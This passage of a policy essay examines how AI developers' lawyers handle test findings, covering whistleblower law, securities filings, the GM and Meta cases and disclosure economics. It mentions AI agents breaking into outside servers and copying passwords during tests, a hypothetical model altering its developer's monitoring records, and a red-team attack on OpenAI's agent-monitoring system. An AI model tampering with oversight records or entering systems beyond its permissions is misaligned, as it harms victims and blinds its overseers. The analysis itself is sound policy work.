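Test records can also contain other people's confidential information. The transcript of a break-in may include the victim's customer records, passwords and an unfixed security flaw. An evaluator who published the whole transcript to support a claim would harm the victim again.

A premature report can be wrong, or accurate but misleading. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the data. Someone who leaked only the lowest or only the highest figure would have made the company's progress look ordinary in the first case and caused alarm in the second. A red-team member who reports a break-in before checking whether the server was real could send an agency looking for a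 victim that does not exist.

These reasons justify removing details and checking the facts first, but not changing an evaluator's conclusion or stopping someone from telling a victim that its passwords are exposed.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical point of contact for METR's study of the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

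OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On 8 October they denied this in a published letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the decision to fire them was not about safety concerns or speaking out.

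The three researchers describe different conversations with OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify which messages. He replied publicly that "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, adds the letter's claim that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI accused her of something unrelated to METR, accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given the access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it.

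OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a slightly different statement, that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that communication with an evaluator was at least part of the complaint. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

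OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may fairly dismiss someone who gives an evaluator secrets that the agreed investigation does not need, but dismissing the technical contact for answering the evaluator's questions would be much harder to defend. The public accounts also do not show what part, if any, OpenAI's lawyers played.

The episode could still affect what other staff are willing to tell evaluators. If employees do not know which message led to a colleague losing his job, they may protect themselves by sending fewer messages or asking a lawyer about each one, and either would slow an investigation. A company can prevent much of this by giving its contact a written list of what to share freely, what needs approval and who can approve it within a day. The list would also protect the company, which could point to the rule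 an employee had broken.

The researchers worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. METR's *Updates* page lists a report dated 22 October on a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found new weaknesses. The relationship therefore continued at least until METR published this unflattering result, although the testing may have happened before the dismissals.

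A company that can end an evaluator's access has influence over that evaluator that isn't written into any redaction clause. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses free model access from them and cannot study their internal systems without their consent.

### Whom California's law protects

SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect different people for different reports. The table follows LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute:

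| Who reports | What the law protects | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law | A government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
| A "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Also reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
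| A contractor or outside evaluator | Nothing under these provisions, unless the person legally counts as an employee | None |

The first row includes a failure to file an incident report, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and a departure from the company's published safety framework. An employee with reasonable cause to think that lawyers have concealed a reportable incident can therefore report it directly to the state, even if the employee turns out to be wrong.

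METR is not on either list of recipients, so if the three OpenAI researchers shared information with it, California's whistleblower law probably did not protect that communication, even if it was useful for safety. The law would protect a complaint to a manager about a suspected violation.

There is a similar problem with Cal OES, which runs the public portal for critical safety incidents but is not one of the recipients for a covered employee's warning about a danger that involves no violation of law. A safety engineer with such a warning would be safer sending it to the attorney general.

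Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and must tell its board about the reports and its responses every quarter. This can keep an awkward finding from getting lost with a middle manager, but the same law lets employees report outside the company without trying the channel first.

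LawAI identifies several gaps in SB 53's whistleblower protections. The definition of covered employees is unclear, and a narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. Engineers can rarely calculate whether a danger reaches the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law. An employee's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, because a court can award damages and the employer carries much of the burden of proof.

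The most important gap for test findings is that SB 53 may not protect outside testers, who are sometimes the first to see a dangerous result. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 helps a little. It protects anyone, including contractors, from trade secret liability for confidentially giving a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But it does not stop a developer from ending a tester's contract or refusing to work with them again.

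In the worked example of 1 February 2027, a model altered its developer's monitoring records during a test. If counsel decide on 5 February that California requires no report, an employee cannot show that the company has missed the deadline before it passes on 16 February. But a covered employee who reasonably believes that the model poses a specific and substantial danger can warn the attorney general on 5 February. If the company does file a report, it should tell the staff who know about the incident that it has done so. As LawAI points out, that gives them less reason to send the authorities their own report.

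### Securities law and the EU directive

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule has an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client.

The first case under this rule involved Kellogg Brown & Root, or KBR, the contractor from the leading Washington privilege case. During internal investigations, KBR had asked witnesses to sign a statement that they would not discuss the interview without prior authorisation from its law department, and that they could lose their jobs if they did. In *In the Matter of KBR, Inc.* (2015), the SEC found that the statement's wording violated the rule, even though it knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from coming forward. KBR paid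 $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

A test finding can become a securities matter if it contradicts what a company has told investors. For example, an employee who thinks that Anthropic's prospectus misstates a risk can report it to the SEC without going through Anthropic's lawyers. The SEC's rule prohibits "any person" from impeding such a report, so it covers private companies too. It does not protect a report about a dangerous model if the report has no connection with securities law.

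The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader than California's law in several ways. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers and former workers as well as employees, if they learned of a breach through their work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. A person with reasonable grounds to believe the information is true can report to an authority without first using the company's internal channel. Staff at a European evaluation firm would therefore probably have protection that their counterparts in California lack.

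Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who disclose information to the public. They must usually have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response within the allowed time, normally three months. They can go public sooner if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success.

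Current and former staff of AI companies made a similar proposal in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat reprinted. They accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted the freedom to warn the public if there was none.

### Why "legal first, always" can break the law

Suppose a company tells its testers not to disclose any finding outside the company until Legal has approved it. This rule is sensible for the company's own statements, but if it covers everything employees say, it has the same defect as KBR's form. California law also forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent employees from reporting suspected violations to the government, and SB 53 adds a similar ban for covered employees' reports about catastrophic risk. In the EU, no employment contract or company policy can waive the directive's protections.

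The company could break these laws even if its lawyers approved every request, because asking for permission reveals who wants to report. Requiring employees to notify the lawyers beforehand has much the same effect. After the SEC's case, KBR changed its form to say that employees needed no authorisation to report possible violations to an agency and did not have to tell the company they had done so.

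A developer could write its rule for test findings like this:

> Send every finding to the incident team at once. Only the incident team may disclose findings on the company's behalf. You may tell a public authority about a suspected violation of law or a serious danger at any time, without our permission and without notifying us.

The first two sentences keep the company's statements accurate and put one person in charge of its deadlines. The third exempts protected reports. The policy should list the authorities and their contact details, since an employee who reports to the wrong recipient may lose protection. It should also state that the exception does not cover disclosures to rival companies, most disclosures to journalists, or disclosures of unrelated customer data. An employee who needs to give an authority one log should not copy a whole database.

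The company then has to make its other documents consistent with its main policy, because a severance agreement, a confidentiality form or a manager's email can still impede a report even when that policy is lawful. Inconsistency is a familiar problem in this industry. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published in 2024, OpenAI was asked whether it followed the strict non-retaliation rules that it required of its suppliers.

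An access agreement can give outside evaluators some of the protection that SB 53 leaves out. It can let them report suspected violations and serious dangers to named authorities, and prohibit the developer from ending their access in response. It can also provide for warning victims. If an evaluator finds that a model has stolen a business's passwords, for example, the agreement might give the developer 24 hours to warn the business, after which the evaluator could do so itself. The developer would still have time to check the facts, but it could not prevent the warning by failing to reply.

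## What interviews, company filings and other industries show about legal review

No published study appears to have measured how lawyers at AI developers review test findings. The closest evidence comes from interviews with lawyers who handle data breaches, comparisons of known AI incidents with companies' securities filings, and inquiries into General Motors and Meta. Drug makers, by contrast, must report serious, unexpected side effects by a fixed deadline even if their lawyers doubt that the drug caused them.

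### How lawyers direct breach investigations

After a data breach, outside lawyers often take charge of the technical investigation as well as the legal response. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how this affects security. They held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with breach lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the specialists who work out how an attacker got in. They found many of the lawyers through lists of firms that cyber insurers approve in advance, and did not interview companies' own general counsel.

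None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told the investigators not to write one. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Many of the lawyers blamed the *Capital One* and *Rutter's* rulings, which had forced companies to hand over such reports. About 75% of one lawyer's cases produced a written report before *Capital One*, and at most 25% did afterwards.

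The lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good. Several avoided commissioning one when the findings were bad or a lawsuit was likely. One lawyer wanted a full report only if the breach had affected nobody, because the company could then learn from the report without any risk of outsiders seeing it. A company that follows this advice will document harmless breaches more thoroughly than serious ones.

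When investigators did write a report, lawyers nearly always helped to word it. One lawyer told them to use no adjectives or adverbs. Some of this editing probably makes reports more accurate, because early explanations can be wrong. In one case, a chief executive immediately blamed a breach on the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before anyone compromised that machine. Other editing is harder to justify. One investigator recalled two or three days of argument because lawyers did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. An AI developer with 72 hours to report an incident could spend all that time on a similar dispute.

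Lawyers also tried to keep security recommendations out of writing. If a report lists nine improvements and the company makes three, a plaintiff can point to the other six after the next breach. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, because staff who hear the advice may leave and some of it is too detailed to remember. One cited a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block.

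Regulators with more power over a company received more information from it. One law firm never gave documents to any regulator and answered questions orally instead. Another lawyer always complied with SEC requests, because the client had to deal with that agency on other matters. Many thought FTC requests were not worth complying with. A state insurance regulator usually got what it wanted from insurers that had suffered breaches, since it could threaten their licences. If AI developers' lawyers reason the same way, they will probably tell more to the EU's AI Office, which can order a recall, than to NIST, which offers voluntary guidance.

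Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They took notes instead of recording the interviews, though they sent participants a summary to check. Some participants also had a stake in the answers. Several lawyers dismissed investigators' recommendations as marketing for further services. Some interviewees suspected specialist breach lawyers of exaggerating the importance of privilege to keep control of the work.

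### How far this carries over to AI testing

A breached company is usually the victim of an outside attacker, and it can hire investigators for a few weeks and tell them to write nothing. An AI developer's own engineers run most of its tests, and they need written results to fix a model and decide whether to release it, so a complete ban on reports would be very hard to follow. Outside counsel were closely involved in OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI still published a 37-page technical report on it.

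The security testing that companies do before any breach is the closest match to red teaming in the interviews. Most lawyers said they would struggle to keep these results confidential in a lawsuit. Several therefore tried to prevent or soften assessments that made a client look bad. One received a terrible assessment and told the testers to leave it as a draft. Still, most interviewees doubted that the legal risk stopped companies from testing, because the security benefits were much larger.

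An AI developer could easily soften wording, leave reports permanently in draft or give recommendations orally. These practices are hard for outsiders to detect because the company still has a test programme and a set of reports, and only the people who saw the earlier drafts know what is missing. An evaluator could check for this with access to version histories, but not from final reports alone.

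### What securities filings say about AI incidents

Lawyers usually review a listed company's securities filings, so the filings can show what survives legal review. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from media reports. Of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could link 307 with 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and event-driven filings from the 12 months after each incident.

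| Most specific thing they found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language often didn't match the incident. Only 84 of the 278 incidents in that group had a filing that mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved. A filing might discuss chatbots, for example, without mentioning that they can give dangerous advice.

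The low figure of four is fairly robust. Chincholikar and Chawla registered their plan in advance, and extending the search to 24 months did not change the overall result. They also read all the relevant filings for 40 randomly chosen incidents in the bottom two groups and found no disclosures their searches had missed. Their coding of the three legal-consequence cases is weak because a second coder disagreed about all of them, but moving those cases between groups barely changes the totals.

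Investors who relied on these filings would therefore have learned very little about AI incidents that the press had already covered. This does not mean the companies broke the law or that lawyers suppressed anything. Many of the incidents were probably immaterial, especially to companies as large as Alphabet and Meta, which account for 167 of the 307.

The incidents that did appear in filings support this explanation. Zillow disclosed about $304 million in charges when it closed its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes. General Motors disclosed a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Most of the others appeared because of lawsuits or investigations. The filings did not specifically mention any of the 57 errors by generative AI.

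If materiality were the whole explanation, companies should disclose severe incidents more often than limited ones. They disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of the 215 limited ones (1.9%), but with so few disclosures, that difference could easily be chance. The study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if companies had disclosed about 13% of severe incidents.

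Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *Whose Risks Count?*. They used three incident databases to check whether a company had warned investors about the *type* of risk involved, both before an incident and in the company's next regular filing. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either time. The companies themselves reported 33 incidents, or 1.7%. That is close to the 1.3% in the smaller study, though the two studies overlap because both use the AI Incident Database.

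Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A car maker can expect lawsuits after its driver-assistance system causes a crash, whereas few people could sue over damage to public debate. A dangerous ability that a red team finds and contains is like the second case because it has not yet injured anyone who could sue, so securities filings are a poor place to look for such findings.

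Companies now write more about AI risk in general. In the more than 30,000 filings covered by *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), the share of companies mentioning it rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But Chincholikar and Chawla found no increase over time in disclosure of the incidents themselves.

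A general warning can become misleading once the event it describes has happened. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents in which the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 45% of them, the company left the passage unchanged, and in another 44% it made changes that added nothing about that risk. If a company tells investors that an AI agent *could* enter an outside system, and keeps that sentence after a break-in, readers may take it to mean that no break-in has ever happened.

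Neither study can show how often companies conceal test findings. Both start with incidents that became public, so they miss any finding that never left the company. They also exclude companies that did not file with the SEC, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company will be a better test, because the public already knows about several incidents that the report could mention.

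### General Motors and the ignition switch

The ignition switch in some General Motors cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. The company took 11 years to recall about 2.6 million cars. Its board hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, his investigators interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents.

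General Motors' lawyers had important information well before the recall. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told a Senate subcommittee that people at the company had noticed airbag failures in the recalled cars from 2007 and knew of a pattern by 2011. One group of in-house lawyers handled safety and another defended lawsuits, but ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, notes that both had representatives on the committees that decided whether to settle. Those committees therefore included both people who knew about the crashes and people responsible for safety. In several cases, outside counsel warned that a jury might award punitive damages, which punish a company for especially bad conduct.

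A settlement committee decides what each case is worth. It can do this competently without anyone asking whether the cases have a common cause or whether the cars are still on the road. Confidential settlements also make it harder for other victims to see the pattern. Insurance Journal (2014) describes lawyers who failed to heed the warnings about punitive damages, and reports Valukas's finding that senior executives knew few details about the switches.

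Valukas's internal investigation of GM found no deliberate cover-up. *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, quotes his finding that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" without an identifiable decision-maker. GM dismissed 15 people, including the vice president in charge of regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer who handled product liability cases. Valukas cleared the chief executive and the general counsel.

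Federal rules give car makers such as General Motors five working days to notify the regulator after they determine that a safety defect exists, but a company can postpone that determination by continuing to study the problem. In May 2014 General Motors admitted that it had missed the deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty at the time. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

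Valukas's conclusions are disputed, partly because his law firm, Jenner & Block, already worked for General Motors. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report a corporate defence against criminal charges. The group's main evidence, given in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, is that General Motors itself had sent the regulator 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled cars by the end of 2013. If so, the government had many of the individual reports but did not recognise the defect in time either.

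An AI developer could repeat this mistake. Suppose three businesses bring claims over three break-ins, a different lawyer settles each claim, and the engineers hear only that the matter has closed. Each settlement might be reasonable, but nobody would have checked whether the same fault in the test network caused all three break-ins. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring its lawyers to send the facts of every claim to the safety team, even when the settlement terms are confidential.

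### Meta's research on young users

The Meta dispute is about what lawyers may tell researchers to do with an unwelcome finding. The District of Columbia sued the company in October 2023, alleging that it had violated consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in that case and later demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of related lawsuits in federal court.

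The four documents are messages in which Meta researchers pass on what lawyers had told them. Judge Yvonne Williams's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in D.C. Superior Court on 23 October 2025, describes them. Two concern advice to remove parts of the research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. A third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth recounts legal advice on a presentation about harmful content that researchers had planned for executives.

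Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up privilege by publicly denying that it hid unwelcome research, because those denials revealed no legal advice. But she accepted that the crime-fraud exception to privilege applied, and read it to include other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. In her view, the lawyers' advice could have obscured Meta's liability in pending lawsuits.

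The ruling required only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for belief. Williams did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed." That reply does not rule out that researchers reworded findings or dropped planned studies. The evidence is also limited because a researcher summarising a lawyer's advice to a colleague may leave out the reasons for it.

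Meta could not overturn the order. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider it in January. The District's highest court declined to intervene in July, according to *Case Updates* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that had supported Meta's position. The court found no "clear and indisputable error", but that standard is hard to meet, so the court did not necessarily agree with Williams.

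A federal judge in California reached the opposite result. Field reports that the judge found the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites an order of 12 January 2026 on the exception and four Meta documents. Lawyers at an AI developer cannot know which approach a court will take.

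Lawyers can correct a report without removing its findings. A lawyer can reasonably tell a red team to replace "the model committed a crime" with "the model entered the server and copied customer records", since the first phrase is a legal conclusion that may be wrong. Telling the team to delete any mention of the copying would remove a fact, and would be especially dangerous now for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both under investigation by the FTC.

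### Two industries where companies must report

Businesses that handle payment card data agree to the card industry's security rules. After a breach, these rules require an industry-certified investigator to examine what happened and the business to share the results. The business's lawyers cannot stop the investigation or keep the report private, because the contract that lets the business accept cards requires both.

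This requirement also explains why Target, the retailer that kept one of its breach reports confidential, ran two investigations. The card companies required one, and Target's lawyers could then run another for legal advice. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ran two investigations primarily to protect privilege. They considered it too expensive and unnecessary. An AI developer that copied Target's method without such a requirement would be doing something that experienced breach lawyers rarely do.

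Drug makers have a more demanding duty. In the United States, the company that holds the approval for a drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration about any side effect that is both serious and unexpected as soon as possible, and within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Serious side effects include those that cause death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. A side effect is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it.

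Several features of this rule make it hard for a company to delay:

- The 15 days run from when the company receives the report, so a long internal debate uses up the time.
- A doctor's or patient's report counts even if the company doubts that the drug caused the harm.
- The company can state that its report is not an admission that the drug was responsible.
- The company must have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting these cases.
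- If it learns more, it has another 15 days to send a follow-up.

Drug companies usually give this work to a dedicated safety unit. The European Union requires each company to have a qualified person responsible for drug safety available at all times. Lawyers can advise that person but cannot extend the deadline.

Clinical trials are a closer parallel to AI tests before release. A doctor running a trial must immediately tell the company about a serious event, whether or not the drug seems responsible. The company then assesses the evidence, which leaves some room to argue about the cause. It must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of deciding that the event qualifies, or within 7 days of first receiving the information if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not say how quickly a red-team member must pass a finding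 to the company's reviewers.

Drug reporting is fast compared with General Motors' 11 years, but companies still miss the deadline. In a 2015 study of about 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014, Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic found that roughly 10% were late. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. Deaths may take longer to investigate, or companies may hesitate more when the news is worse.

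The duty also covers only the kinds of findings it defines. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding unfavourable results from trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children. The company settled for $2.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. A good system for reporting individual side effects had not required the company to publish a broader finding that the drug might not work for children.

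AI findings are also more varied than drug reports. A safety unit can process thousands of drug reports using much the same form, but AI findings about a stolen password, a false tip to the police and a new way to make a weapon need different experts and recipients. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats many features of reporting systems, such as mandatory thresholds and near-miss reports, as choices that suit some purposes better than others.

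### Who owned the deadline, and who could stop the report

| Case | Who owned the deadline | Who could override whom | What people wrote down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Often outside lawyers, who coordinated the whole response | Lawyers could stop or reword the investigators' report | Often no final report |
| General Motors | Nobody whom investigators could identify | Committees passed the problem on without a clear decision | Settlement files, but no timely finding of a defect |
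| Meta | No reporting deadline was at issue | Lawyers allegedly told researchers to remove or limit findings | Research, and messages about the legal advice |
| Payment cards | The breached business, under its contract | Lawyers could not cancel the certified investigation | A report shared with the card industry |
| Drug side effects | The drug company, usually through its safety unit | Lawyers could not lawfully extend the 15 days | Each case and the date the company received it |

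These cases are too few and too different to prove which feature matters most. Two of the companies also became famous because something went wrong. A car maker whose lawyers promptly passed along a pattern of crashes would not have prompted a 325-page investigation, so its good practice would be much less visible.

General Motors had only five working days, so a deadline alone does not explain the differences. The drug rule stood apart because its deadline started when the company received a side effect report, a date that anyone can check later, whereas a company can argue for years about when it "determined" that a defect existed. The reasonable-belief rules in New York and Illinois fall between the two, because people can still disagree about when the facts became strong enough.

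Under a rule modelled on drug reporting, a developer with the hypothetical log of 1 February 2027 would have to report by 16 February, even if counsel and engineers still disagreed about what the model had done. California also allows 15 days, but the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which is a less certain date. A drug company can report a death and say it does not know the cause, whereas a California developer has to explain why the facts meet a legal definition.

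A developer that keeps dated log entries and makes someone responsible for the deadline would already have much of what the drug companies have. It could add a rule that the testers' original report stays unchanged. Counsel could still correct an error or object to a disclosure, but only in a separate, dated memo, so they could not quietly delete what they objected to.

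## Whether reporting duties discourage testing, and what safe harbours could change

If an AI developer has to send every bad result to a regulator, it may run fewer of the tests that produce bad results. It mostly learns about dangerous behaviour by testing its models, and it largely decides how much testing to do, whereas a drug company often learns of a side effect because a doctor or patient reports it.

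### Why a company might prefer not to know

Knowing about a danger adds to a company's legal risk. A jury may award punitive damages against a company that knew and did nothing, and the deadline for reporting starts to run once the developer has the relevant facts. A developer that never runs the test avoids both problems, at least until somebody gets hurt. The legal risk may also be growing. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the US administration's embrace of legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflict over who pays.

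Companies can also collect information without calling it evidence of harm. According to a commentary from the AI Incident Database, many gather "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports but aren't labelled as incidents.

Reporting duties probably discourage some types of testing more than others. Developers need most of their test results to build and sell a model, so legal risk probably won't stop those tests. It is more likely to deter optional searches. Nobody required Anthropic to search its old transcripts for further break-ins, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against it. Anthropic went ahead, but no US law at the time clearly required it to report what it found, so its decision is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a strict duty.

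### What the economic models assume

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might disclose bad news without a legal duty. Suppose five sellers have products with expected harms of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and buyers assume that a silent seller's product has the average harm, 30. The sellers at 10 and 20 gain by revealing their figures. The average among the remaining three is then 40, so the seller at 30 reveals its figure too, followed by the seller at 40. Only the seller at 50 stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product is the most harmful.

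This "unravelling" happens only if buyers know that every seller has the information and sellers can disclose it credibly at no cost. Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer has run, so when it discloses nothing, they cannot tell whether it is withholding a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a firm that does not know its product's risk at first but can pay to find out. Consumers cannot see whether the firm has tested, so firms with bad news can pass for firms that never tested.

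A numerical illustration shows how well they can hide. Suppose expected harm is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and half of all firms test. The silent firms are the untested half, whose average harm is 50, and the tested firms with the worst results. The outcome is stable when consumers assume a harm of about 58.6 for any silent firm. Tested firms below that figure disclose. Those above it, about 20.7% of all firms, stay silent, and their average harm is 79.3. The average among all silent firms then matches what consumers assumed:

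(0.5 × 50 + 0.207 × 79.3) ÷ 0.707 ≈ 58.6

A firm that has measured a harm of 90 can therefore stay silent, and consumers will assume its harm is 58.6. If 99% of firms tested, consumers would assume about 91, and almost no firm would benefit from staying silent.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms test less when disclosure is mandatory, because they can no longer advertise good results and withhold bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, since mandatory disclosure gives consumers the bad news that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more good news. The same is true if firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the two rules have the same effect because consumers expect full compensation.

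The model fits AI imperfectly. The extra tests under voluntary disclosure help consumers only when the results are good, whereas people want dangerous-capability tests mainly to learn about bad results. The model also leaves out a firm's ability to fix a flaw privately, which is probably the best reason to value a test whose result stays secret. Finally, it deals with customers, who can react to silence by not buying, but a business whose server an AI model enters during a test may never have bought anything from the developer.

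An earlier economic model gives less support to the idea that reporting duties do harm by discouraging tests. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation, because people also pay for information that gets them a better deal without making anything more valuable. He concluded that only buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, a category that includes developers selling access to AI models.

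Shavell assumed that buyer and seller know equally little before anyone investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption. Their example is a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects that water underneath it threatens the foundations. If the law requires owners to disclose a surveyor's findings, those with the strongest suspicions may not hire a surveyor, because without a report buyers can't tell their houses from anyone else's. These are the owners who should investigate, because finding the problem early would let them repair it. An AI developer whose engineers already suspect a flaw is in much the same position.

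Bar-Gill and Porat also point out that a right to silence means little if a buyer can ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. The FTC and the EU's AI Office can already demand that kind of information from developers, so abolishing reporting duties would not always let developers stay silent.

### A worked example

None of these papers measures how AI developers behave, but simple arithmetic shows when a reporting duty would change a decision. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. Repairing the flaw early saves the developer $50 million, but reporting it costs $40 million in penalties, legal fees and lost business. Before subtracting the cost of the test, the expected gain in millions of dollars is:

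0.1 × (50 − 40) = 1

The developer does not run the test, because it would spend $2 million to gain $1 million. Now suppose a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal consequences of a prompt and candid report, cuts the cost of reporting to $10 million:

0.1 × (50 − 10) = 4

The developer now runs the test and comes out $2 million ahead. It tests only if reporting costs less than $30 million, so a safe harbour that cut the cost only to $35 million would not change its decision. If early repair saved $80 million, the developer would test even without a safe harbour.

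The example assumes that the developer obeys the reporting law. A dishonest developer could run the test, fix the flaw and tell nobody. Reporting costs $40 million without the safe harbour and $10 million with it, and concealment is cheaper unless the expected penalty exceeds that cost. A safe harbour can therefore encourage companies to report as well as to test.

### Other reasons to test

**A duty to test.** In the example, an expected penalty of just over $1 million for skipping the test would be enough to make the developer run it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, but they doubt that regulators know enough. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial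 testing of the most capable models. California requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. US federal testing before release is voluntary, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

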